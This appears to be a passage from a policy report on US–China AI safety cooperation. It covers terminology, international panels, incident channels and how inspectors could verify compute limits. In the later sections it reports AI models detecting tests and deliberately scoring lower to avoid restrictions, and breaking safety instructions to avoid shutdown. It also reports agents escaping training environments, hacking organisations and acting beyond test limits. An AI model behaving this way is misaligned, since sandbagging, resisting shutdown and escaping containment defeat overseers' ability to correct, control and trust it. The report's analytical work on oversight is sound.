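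Some American terms had no exact Chinese counterpart. In American doctrine, a "decision point" is a point in space and time at which a commander expects to make a key decision. The nearest concept Tsinghua CISS found was decision-making, the whole process in which a commander receives an order, works out what the superior wants, judges the situation and decides. If the two countries agreed that a human must be in charge at every decision point, an American officer might think that approving the final choice was enough, while a Chinese officer might think the rule also covered the earlier analysis, which an AI system could do alone under the American interpretation.

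The difference between the entries on transparency matters more for verification. The American experts define transparency as how much information people can get about an AI system. The Chinese experts want people to be able to understand how a system works, but add that transparency must not harm national interests. Under that definition, a Chinese official who promised to be transparent about an incident could still withhold the details.

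The American experts also set numerical thresholds. They define a catastrophic risk as one of an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment immediately unusable. For the United States, with about 340 million people, the first threshold is

$$0.20 \times 340 \text{ million} = 68 \text{ million people}$$

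For China, the threshold is about 280 million. A pandemic that killed ten million Americans would not meet the definition unless it also disabled half the country's infrastructure. The definition would be useless as a trigger for the incident channel, though it may suit discussions of the worst outcomes.

In the Chinese entry on "loss of control", published by Tsinghua CISS, the military law specialist Li Qiang suggests borrowing two tests that lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it supports the group and also helps to organise or plan its military actions. It has "effective control" only if it directly orders the particular acts. If a company told an AI agent to look for software flaws and the agent broke into another company's network on its own initiative, the company might have had overall control of the agent, but it would not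 have had effective control.

Some disagreements were about forecasts, which cannot be settled with a glossary. In January 2025 Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses human abilities in every area. Xiao said that Chinese experts were fiercely divided over this. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) reports that by September 2026 the chief executive of DeepSeek and a co-founder of Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies, had both discussed AGI in public.

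Dong Ting, a member of the Chinese terminology group, valued the work mainly because it showed where the two sides' perceptions of risk differed. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) argues that countries compete over the definition of AI risk itself. Talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models", for example, presents American companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. So Dong thinks a single framework is neither achievable nor necessary. An alert line needs at least one definition that both operators use, though Dong may be right about AI governance in general.

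### What *anquan* covers

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which creates a practical problem for any agreement on testing. Suppose both governments promised to release no frontier model until it had passed an *anquan* test, which the English text called a "safety" test. An American laboratory would probably check whether the model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid, and whether it might escape human control.

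A Chinese company would also have other things to check. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes standards, in effect since that November, that require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it monthly, and guard against 31 risks. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, come first on the list. One of the bodies that drafted the standards helped create a set of sample questions that treats efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as a threat to unity. When the researchers asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving that culture, two gave stock answers that named none.

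An American model that answered helpfully could therefore fail the Chinese test, and a Chinese model could pass that test's political questions while having dangers the American laboratory would have caught. Both governments could still truthfully report that their companies had tested for *anquan*.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which some Western researchers took as a sign that Chinese companies shared their worries about catastrophic risk. China Media Project questions this reading because ten of the signatories had helped write the standards, and concludes that they probably understood the pledge as putting political security first. This evidence shows that *anquan* includes censorship, but the word may still cover other dangers. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which the CISS entry on loss of control quotes at length, warns that AI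 might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control.

Both delegations in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations talks recognised that the Chinese term *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, "does not map cleanly" onto American ideas of AI security. They thought compatible evaluation methods were a more realistic near-term goal than uniform standards. Each country could then keep its own tests, as long as the other could understand the results. Test reports would have to name the specific danger, such as "gives useful help in making a pathogen", instead of using the word *anquan*.

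### Singapore, Switzerland and other hosts

A host country gives the experts somewhere to meet. Xiao writes that American and Chinese researchers have fewer and fewer chances to talk directly, and that some fear taking part will make later travel or academic exchange harder. The National Committee's delegations asked Washington to ease visas for Chinese scholars attending conferences on chips and AI. Meeting in a third country avoids part of this problem. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that another series of unofficial talks convened in Thailand in May 2024, around the time officials were meeting in Geneva.

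Switzerland provides a meeting place in Geneva, where mediators and diplomats already work and where the first official AI talks took place, but it has no particular say over what the experts discuss there. Singapore has taken a more active part. In April 2025 its government held a conference of more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including people from leading American companies, Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The conference produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published in May.

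The Singapore Consensus divides research into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and monitoring and controlling them after release. It argues that rivals can share some of this work, such as verification methods, without losing much of an advantage, as competing aircraft makers do with safety information. The focus on research made the document easier to agree on, because a company can study how to shut down a dangerous model without promising to shut one down. That focus also limits what the Singapore meeting achieved, since the participants did not agree on how much risk is acceptable or who should decide. The National Committee's delegations have suggested Singapore as one of several countries to invite to talks on extreme AI risks.

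### A crisis line that neither side would own

The CATALINK project of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit, proposes a communication system that leaders of nuclear-armed states could use in a crisis. The hardware and software would be simple and openly published, so every government could examine them for hidden weaknesses. Messages would have several possible routes, in case an attack or disaster brought down ordinary networks.

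The same idea could serve the US–China incident channel. Neither government would readily trust encryption equipment that the other had built, but a third party could supply a design that both could inspect. Checking a messaging device is easier than authenticating the machines that the Trilateral Initiative designed to measure secret plutonium, because each government can keep its own device, and the device never has to measure anything secret.

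But equipment is probably not the main obstacle. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defense secretary, even though the call was technically possible. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write in the full title of *Before the first AI crisis* that the two capitals need "a habit of talking", which equipment cannot supply. IST has also tried to build that habit through its own meetings. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly and Beall describe quiet preparatory talks in Shanghai and Beijing, where they tested frameworks and looked for common ground on loss of control. Kelly has worked on the National Security Council staff and Beall at the Pentagon.

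### Evidence of influence on governments

The strongest claim of influence concerns November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Kahl said the Brookings–CISS participants had agreed on this principle and were proud that the two presidents had endorsed it. Forrest went further, saying that it "came from the publication of a common glossary".

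The dates fit, since the glossary had appeared eleven weeks earlier, but the American list has no entry on nuclear command, and the Chinese experts considered "meaningful human control" an academic phrase. Washington also did not need persuading, because its 2022 review of nuclear policy had already promised to keep a human involved in these decisions. Nine months before the glossary came out, Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) quoted Bonnie Glaser, a China expert at the German Marshall Fund, as saying that the White House wanted to engage Beijing on AI in nuclear command.

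Beijing had never made such a statement before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), so its public position did change. But there are other possible reasons for the change. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the official talks of May 2024. The promise may also have been easy to make; one expert told Breaking Defense that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" to it. The unofficial talks may still have helped, because CISS had the contacts to explain American thinking to Chinese officials. However, Kahl and Forrest cited no memo or negotiator's account showing that this happened.

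The 2026 agenda contains similar traces. In October 2025, the National Committee's delegations called for talks on testing methods. The following May, Xiao proposed exchanges on safety evaluation and a way to communicate about incidents. By November, Bessent's programme included both. But many people were proposing these ideas by then, and the United States had itself suggested an alert system.

The 2026 texts are also evidence that the glossary had little influence. Two years after experts from both countries had published definitions of artificial intelligence, the two governments could not agree on one name for the technology, and they created an incident channel without defining an incident. The unofficial talks had prepared people and ideas, but their definitions did not make it into the official documents.

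### Three objections

Critics can point out that the Chinese participants are not independent of the state. Tsinghua is a public university and a founding member of CnAISDA, the state-backed network that China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, according to AI Safety in China. Yao and Fu Ying have both spoken publicly in connection with CnAISDA's work. Some of the Chinese experts' proposals also suit Beijing. Xiao, for instance, wants governments to avoid new sanctions just before a dialogue. But Xiao also criticises Beijing for not setting out a clear agenda.

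The usual defence of including experts close to the Chinese government is that experts with no connection to it could not influence it. Kyle Chan of Brookings made a related point about official talks in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), stressing the value of a "green light from the top in China". In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in Beijing, argued that talking shows Washington where China's AI is going and what its weaknesses are. Her argument will persuade some Americans, but it also gives Beijing a reason to control who attends. Closeness to the state is tolerable in people who carry messages and explain terms, but it would disqualify them from judging whether China was keeping a promise.

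The talks also draw on a small group of people. People from Tsinghua took part in the Brookings talks, the Shaikh Group's meetings, the scientists' dialogues and the Singapore conference. Several of these groups may reach the same conclusion partly because the same people took part. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommends bringing in more scientists, technical experts and people from industry.

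Replacing the regular participants would sacrifice some of the trust between the Brookings and CISS teams, much of which Meserole credits to private dinners and years of acquaintance. Xiao said that CISS also drew on a pool of more than 20 Chinese experts, some of whom contributed without attending every meeting. It may be better to keep the core group and add engineers from Chinese AI companies, because their absence in Geneva was a greater weakness than the repeated attendance of the same people.

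Finally, some of the talks' funders and participants have interests at stake. Forrest's company, Fortescue, sells most of its iron ore to China and benefits from stable relations. Meserole now runs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. The Chinese delegation to the National Committee's talks included the executive secretary of China's semiconductor industry association and an executive of a silicon wafer maker. The joint text recommended replacing broad restrictions on advanced chips with case-by-case permits.

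Brookings says it is committed to independence, and nobody obviously profits from one definition of "decision point" over another. Conflicts of interest are a greater concern when the experts advise on trade. Readers can judge how far to discount the National Committee's advice on chips because the document lists the Chinese delegates and their employers. The Shaikh Group's meetings were secret, so outsiders could not check them in the same way.

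## International scientific panels and agencies for AI

Governments have also created official bodies that could give Washington and Beijing a common set of facts about AI. Officials can cite these bodies more easily than a private dialogue, because governments commissioned their work. Two review published research, national institutes test models, and China has founded an organisation that focuses mainly on development and diplomacy.

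### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned a regular scientific review of the most capable AI systems. Yoshua Bengio, a convener of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, chairs the review. Its second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026. The field moves too fast for an annual review, so the team also issued two short updates in late 2025, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

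The writers summarise evidence and do not recommend policies. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) nominated advisers to comment on drafts. The advisers do not approve the text, and Bengio has final responsibility for it. A government that nominates an adviser therefore supports the project without accepting its conclusions.

China nominated an adviser for the second edition, but the United States did not. Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back the second edition after backing the first. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed drafts, but no developer from mainland China is listed as a reviewer. Nine of the 14 people in the secretariat work for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the other five work for Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

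When experts disagree, Bengio and colleagues describe each camp and cite its publications. On loss of control, they report that some experts think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They trace the dispute to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will use it. This is more useful than a vague compromise, but it does not show how many experts are in each camp or where they come from, so a negotiator cannot tell whether American experts disagree with Chinese ones or mostly with each other.

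### The UN Panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance through resolution 79/325. According to Fudan University, the panel supplies evidence, and the dialogue gives governments a place to discuss policy.

The Panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations (2026). The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. Two are American, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, and two are Chinese, Haitao Song and Jian Wang. Members serve as individuals and have promised not to take instructions from any government. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the Panel. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists Germany, Japan, Spain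 and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropic fund, as donors, but not the American or Chinese government.

The resolution limits both bodies to non-military AI. The Panel therefore cannot assess autonomous weapons or the use of AI in nuclear command, which was the subject of Biden and Xi's 2024 joint statement. It can study the frontier models that the incident channel is supposed to cover, but not their military uses.

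The Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, about three months after its first meeting, and plans a comprehensive one for 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The text represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The Panel's mandate includes recording scientific disagreements, but the report's passage on loss of control describes none. The report lists jobs, productivity and biological misuse among the subjects on which the Panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions, but not loss of control. Someone who read only this report might think experts agree about the danger of losing control far more than they do.

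The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Its four themes were the opportunities and implications of AI, the gaps between countries, safety, and human rights. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* describes the Dialogue's purpose as discussing cooperation and sharing lessons, so the Dialogue does not negotiate rules. Its breadth makes it a poor place for the United States and China to agree on what counts as an incident, but it could help other countries adopt a definition the two had already agreed on.

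The UN report and the Safety Report are less independent than they look. Bengio leads or co-leads both. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, two members of the UN Panel, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. The Panel also cites the Safety Report repeatedly. A sceptical government could reasonably give agreement between the two less weight than agreement between fully independent sources.

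### Institutes that test models

Several governments have set up institutes to test AI models. These tests provide evidence that a literature review cannot. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI on the steps an AI system would need to take to copy itself. Bengio and colleagues report that the models did well at obtaining computing power but that their results on other steps varied. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has developed tests of how easily attackers can hijack AI agents.

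The United Nations report lists the institutes' international network among the existing forums for governments, scientists and developers, but describes them all as "thematic, partial and ad hoc". China's counterpart to the foreign institutes is CnAISDA.

No such institute is neutral on its own, because each one answers to a government. NIST is part of the US Commerce Department, which writes the export controls on AI chips. A Chinese company that gave NIST a model to test would be giving information to the department that restricts its supply of chips. An American company would have similar worries about sending a model to CnAISDA.

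The institutes could avoid this problem by exchanging tests instead of models. Each country would run the same tests on its own models and share the results, which fits Bessent's plan to compare test methods. But each government would have to trust the other's results, and the UN Panel points out that even a developer's own government mostly sees the test data the developer chooses to share. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, and some have deliberately scored lower on dangerous skills when told that a high score would bring restrictions. Even an honest institute could therefore understate a model's dangerous skills.

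### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* reported that Chinese officials called it a "useful supplement" to the UN and wanted the UN to remain the "main channel" for governing AI. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, but WAICO is outside the UN system, as Caixin Global (2026) notes. Its founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia.

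Eight more countries joined WAICO soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). In August WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance, so it is too early to judge who will control its staff or budget. Its early appeal is based more on development than on frontier safety. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) emphasises the voice that WAICO gives developing countries, and lists 5,000 training places for them among the results of the conference where China launched it.

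These are real benefits for countries with few AI specialists, and they help explain why governments joined. They do not help the United States find out what a Chinese laboratory is doing. WAICO could eventually publish technical standards that both countries use, but the United States would have to trust a body that China founded and hosts.

### Loss of control in two reports

The incident channel still needs a definition of a serious loss of control. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". In February 2026 they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause this, but those capabilities were improving.

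The United Nations report offers no such definition. It warns that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act, and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will follow instructions. It also says that AI systems in laboratories have already broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The two texts are compatible, but a negotiator would quote the first to play down the danger and the second to call for urgent action.

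In the earlier example, engineers delete an escaped copy of a model within an hour. The Safety Report's definition does not count this as loss of control, because regaining control was quick and easy. A channel that used this definition would carry a warning only once the situation was close to hopeless. The UN Panel's concern about agents that violate instructions would cover the escape, but also an agent that deleted the wrong file.

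Another part of the Safety Report is more useful for drafting an agreement. It lists seven capabilities that could contribute to loss of control, and defines them only by what a system does and the effects of its actions, without assumptions about what it wants or experiences. They include evading oversight, which means getting around or disabling monitoring, and autonomous replication, which includes a system making copies of itself. A negotiator could use these definitions to write a trigger such as "an AI system disables its monitoring, or copies itself to a computer that its operator has not authorised".

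The same chapter suggests grading incidents by how critical the systems around the AI are, what resources it can reach and what it has permission to do. An escape by an agent that could run a power grid would then rank above one by a customer service chatbot. The two governments would still have to choose the thresholds, which the chapter acknowledges are hard to set.

The reports also go out of date quickly. The Safety Report covers evidence published before December 2025. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, published in September 2026, describes incidents from the following summer. In July, OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic found that its own models had compromised three other organisations that month. Models from Google and the Chinese company Moonshot also acted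 outside the intended limits of safety tests.

These incidents do not necessarily contradict the February judgement, which concerns systems that nobody can bring back under control, but they make it a poor guide to what the channel should handle. Bengio was much blunter by September, when he told the Security Council that agents had escaped containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks on their own (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). A negotiator could cite the speech as a warning, but it has not had the outside review that the Safety Report has.

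### Assessing a field and judging a state

Both reports summarise what researchers know about AI in general. A finding that models can recognise tests, for example, is not an accusation against any government. Judging a state's conduct, by contrast, means deciding whether that named state kept a particular promise, which requires an agreed rule and evidence that the state may want to hide.

For a scientific panel, the escape of Moonshot's model is one more example of an agent exceeding its limits. But if the incident channel had already been working, with a rule that each country must report an escape within 24 hours, anyone judging compliance would have to find out when Moonshot noticed the escape, when it told Beijing, and whether Beijing then warned Washington in time. The evidence would be in company logs and government messages, which no scientific journal will publish.

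Governments accept assessment more easily because they do not have to admit inspectors or reveal secrets, and they can quote the findings they like and ignore the rest. The test-ban seismologists had the same advantage, which the IAEA lacks.

A government that opposes rules on AI may still not want an officially backed assessment of the dangers, because a finding that a danger is serious strengthens the case for rules. Washington's withdrawal of support from the Safety Report shows that a scientific body can lose a major government's support even if it has never judged any government.

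### The argument over the UN

At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Kratsios had made the same objection after the September summit. The UN Panel's figures support the American case. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Limits on frontier AI would therefore fall mostly on American companies, while nearly all General Assembly votes belong to countries with no frontier AI companies.

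The Panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it. Yet it starts from the premise that the UN is the "foremost global forum" for risks of this kind, and calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, scientists and governments. The suggestion is mild, but an American official who expected the Panel to promote a larger role for the UN could also fairly cite it.

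The American argument is weak because the Panel cannot regulate anyone. Opposition to the UN cannot fully explain Washington's behaviour, because the United States also declined to back the Safety Report, which is not a UN project. Moving a scientific body out of the UN might therefore not be enough to win American support.

China argues that every country should have an equal voice and that rules should respect national sovereignty. The best evidence for the first point is a UN estimate, which the Panel quotes, that 118 countries take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. Frontier models will affect those countries, but they have little influence over how companies build them.

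The position also suits Beijing because China can expect support from many developing countries, and America's technical lead counts for less where every state has one vote. An emphasis on sovereignty would also give China grounds to refuse foreign inspectors. But by founding WAICO outside the UN, Beijing has weakened its claim that the UN should be the main channel, even if it calls the new body a supplement. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* contrasts WAICO's "PRC-led" approach with an American one based on export controls, which makes the organisation look more like a rival bloc than a shared forum.

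Washington could easily regard WAICO as a tool of Beijing. Beijing could make a similar case against the institutes, since the American one belongs to the department that restricts China's access to chips and the British one belongs to a close American ally. Both governments have a weaker case against the UN Panel. It has two members from each country, and its government donors are American allies, so Washington would have to object to the UN itself.

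China still nominates an adviser to the Safety Report, but the US government has stopped supporting it, even though American companies reviewed the drafts. Beijing could nevertheless call the report Western, because British officials dominate its secretariat and most of its writers work at Western institutions.

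## What a neutral inspector of frontier AI would have to do

To decide whether a government has kept a promise about AI, an inspector needs a declaration, evidence to compare it with, and a rule for judging any discrepancy between them. How hard this would be depends on the promise. The United States and China might plausibly promise to report serious incidents, test models before release, or give notice of very large training runs.

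### Reporting an incident

A report through the incident channel would have to state what the AI system did, when the company noticed, and whether the system was back under control. The government sending the report would depend on its own companies for these facts, and the US government has begun to demand them. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the White House's AI task force told American developers in October 2026 to report rogue behaviour. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, traced the task force's first action to a model that Anthropic was testing, which had submitted visa applications. Such applications do little damage, so a channel limited to serious harm would exclude them, though one that covered any unplanned action outside a test might include them.

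A neutral inspector would have little to measure until someone alleged that a country had failed to report an incident, when it would have to consult the company's logs. A neutral body could prepare for such disputes by having companies deposit a digital fingerprint of their incident logs every day. The fingerprint reveals nothing about a log's contents, but if a company later altered the log, it would no longer match the fingerprint.

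The body would judge whether the incident met the agreed definition and whether the warning came in time. It could not show that a company had logged everything, so the first suspicion that records were missing would probably have to come from a whistleblower or the other country's intelligence services.

### Testing a model before release

Under a promise to test models, each company would declare which tests it had run and how the model scored. The inspector would have to confirm that the company had tested the model it released, not a less dangerous version. Scher and Thiergart add that the process must protect both sides' secrets and that the tests must work.

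An inspector could run the tests in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides the data from both. The inspector could also take a fingerprint of the model's weights there and later compare it with the model on sale. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not protect the data from a well-resourced state.

The UK AI Security Institute already tests leading models before and after release, and companies use the results to strengthen their safeguards, according to the British government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The institute therefore acts as an adviser, but an inspector would also have to judge whether a company had tested its models hard enough. Governments would probably want to set the acceptable score themselves, because it depends on how much risk they will take. *Verifying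 International Agreements on AI* points out that verifying that a model scores below an agreed limit proves little unless someone has separately shown that models below that limit are safe.

A rule about release also leaves out models that a company uses only internally, which may be its most capable ones.

### How many chips matter, and how often to look

Companies would declare the planned size, site and dates of each training run above a set compute threshold. The inspector would measure the number of chips, their hours of use and the electricity consumed, and judge whether anyone could have completed an undeclared run above the threshold. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) records that from October 2023 until January 2025, an American executive order required reports on runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. California law now uses the same figure, and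 the European Union uses 10<sup>25</sup>.

Researchers usually count compute in units of the Nvidia H100, a chip that can perform almost 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that each delivers 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations. A run at the threshold then needs

$$\frac{10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^{11}\ \text{chip-seconds} \approx 2.9\ \text{million chip-days}$$

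That is about 29,000 chips for 100 days.

The IAEA's significant quantity is an amount of material, and eight kilograms of plutonium remain eight kilograms however long a state keeps them. Compute is work done over time, so the number of hidden chips that matters depends on how long they can run. Rahman uses a model by the research group Epoch AI to estimate the longest sensible run. At the current pace, a run longer than about four and a half months loses to one that starts later with better chips, better algorithms and more money. An evader would therefore need

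$$\frac{2.9\ \text{million chip-days}}{137\ \text{days}} \approx 21{,}000\ \text{chips}$$

Rahman estimates that if a strict agreement slowed AI progress, a training run could sensibly last 740 days, and about 3,900 chips would be enough. A rough AI counterpart to the significant quantity is therefore 20,000 undeclared H100s today, or 4,000 under an agreement that works. Inspectors would have to find smaller hidden sites if an agreement slowed progress more.

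The timeliness goal follows from the same arithmetic. If a state hides $N$ chips, inspectors must look, and governments must respond, before the run ends:

$$\text{inspection interval} + \text{response time} \le \frac{2.9\ \text{million}}{N}\ \text{days}$$

If a state used 29,000 hidden chips for a training run, governments that wanted 60 days to respond would need inspections at least every 40 days. With 100,000 chips, the run would take only 29 days, and monthly inspections could miss it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest would be hard to conceal. The IAEA's one-month detection goal for separated plutonium would therefore be short enough for the smaller sites but too long for the larger ones. Late detection would also be a serious problem, because a finished run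 produces a file that the state can copy and hide.

Small counting errors also matter. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and another 1.12 million only to China as a whole. Inspectors who miscounted those 1.12 million chips by 3% could miss about 34,000, enough to complete a threshold run in 86 days if each performed like an H100.

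The comparison with plutonium is imperfect because physics determines roughly how much plutonium makes a bomb, whereas nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. The 20,000 chips are significant only in the sense that someone could use them to break the rule.

### What wears the threshold down

Better algorithms have historically cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, a model that now needs 29,000 chips for 100 days would need about 9,700 after one year and 1,100 after three.

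Those numbers matter because satellite images may not reveal smaller sites. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually has large, distinctive cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a computer program that recognised every data centre above that size in a set of satellite images and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips has the same sort of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. After a year of ordinary progress, the equivalent of today's threshold run could therefore fit in a building that satellites might miss.

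Governments could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but that would bring in more companies, and it would make another form of evasion cheaper. In distributed training, a developer splits a run between many small sites connected over the internet. Each site works alone for a while before sharing compressed updates with the others. Rahman simulated a developer who keeps every site at or below 16 H100-equivalents, with an ordinary 100-megabit connection:

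| Size of run (FLOP) | Sites | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 34 | $31 million |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

The largest run would need about 75,000 chips. Because small sites can hold only small models, it would produce a model no better than one from an efficient single-site run of about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Dispersing training to evade today's threshold would therefore be expensive, though it would be cheap if the threshold were a hundred times lower. The largest published experiment with the main technique reached only 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, so the figures for the biggest runs are extrapolations.

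Distillation also weakens the threshold. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. A rule that counts only the compute used to train the small model would miss this. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that if an agreement limited the use of AI-written text in training, inspectors could search training data for it, but only at sites they knew about.

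Developers can also use more compute when a model is answering, by letting it reason for longer or try many solutions. Rahman notes that this can substitute for some of the compute spent on training. A threshold on training compute does not cover this extra compute, and monitoring every use of a model would be far more intrusive than monitoring a few large training runs.

### How inspectors might check

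*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent layers of verification, three technical and three based on people. It concludes that states could eventually become confident of each other's compliance, but that someone determined could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

Chips are easiest to track at the factory, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips and only three firms make the memory they need. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that could begin within about a year, covering where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. A chip could help prove its location by answering signals from computers at known places. The reply cannot travel faster than light, so a quick answer shows that the chip is near. But anyone who extracted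 the chip's secret key could fake the reply from elsewhere.

Inspectors with access to a data centre could already count its chips and install cameras. To find out what the chips are doing, they could measure power use or attach devices that record the network traffic between chips. They probably could not distinguish training from other work using power readings alone if the operator were trying to disguise it.

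A blunter method is to limit how much data can leave a group of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips that have fast connections to each other but an outside link just large enough to send answers to users. The limit would have to be severe. In Rahman's simulation, cutting each small site's connection from 100 megabits a second to 10 raised the cost of a 10<sup>25</sup> run from $31 million to $2.8 billion. An inspector could enforce such a limit at a known data centre, but not at a secret one with an ordinary internet connection.

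Partial re-running checks the operator's account of what the chips did. The operator keeps a record of each job, with its code, its data and saved copies of the model along the way. The inspector picks short stretches at random, repeats them on separate computers and compares the results. Suppose that a site with 100,000 chips hides a threshold run over 100 days. It must invent false records for 29% of its chip time, and if every false stretch fails the check, an inspector who repeats ten has a 97% chance of catching one:

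$$1 - 0.71^{10} \approx 0.97$$

At a site with a million chips, the false share is only 2.9%, so the inspector would have to repeat about 80 stretches for a 90% chance of including a false one. The method also assumes that an operator cannot write false records that pass, and researchers have yet to develop good tests of that assumption.

Secure hardware would keep the records automatically. One version adds a tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip to compare the chip's memory with the work the operator declared. Scher and Thiergart thought one such design could be ready to fit to existing chips within two years, but both countries would have to trust whoever built the processor. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters and leaves a cluster without a processor that both sides must trust, though it does not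 address undeclared chips.

Inspectors could interview engineers, who may notice what instruments miss, and a whistleblower could reveal a secret site of any size. Neither method needs new technology, but both depend on how many people know about the secret work and how loyal they are. An engineer who reported a secret Chinese state project would take an enormous risk.

| Method | Readiness | Need for a third party |
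|---|---|---|
| Satellites and intelligence | In use | None |
| Chip tracking | Some checks possible within about a year | Useful for a register that both sides can consult |
| Data centre inspection | Possible now, with permission | Optional, since rivals could inspect each other |
| Power and network monitoring | Needs research | Useful for holding the data |
| Partial re-running | Needs research and a secure site | Strong, unless the rivals guard a site jointly |
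| Secure hardware | Basic features exist, but not proof against states | Useful for checking the design |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Possible now, with uncertain results | Strong, because a rival's interviewers may look like recruiters |

A third party is most valuable when an inspection requires handling the other country's code. American inspectors could count chips in a Chinese data centre without learning much about the models, but re-running training jobs would show them how Chinese companies build their models. Chinese inspectors who re-ran American training jobs would learn the same about American companies. Testing an unreleased model raises a similar problem.

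### Two designs for an inspectorate

Belfield and Scher and colleagues both want international oversight of frontier training, but they would give control of it to different people.

Like the IAEA, Belfield's International AI Agency would both spread the benefits of AI and check safeguards. It would grow out of the network of national testing institutes, starting with shared tests and only later trying data centre inspections. National regulators would do most of the supervision, and the agency would check the regulators. A companion agreement would let countries import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their rules.

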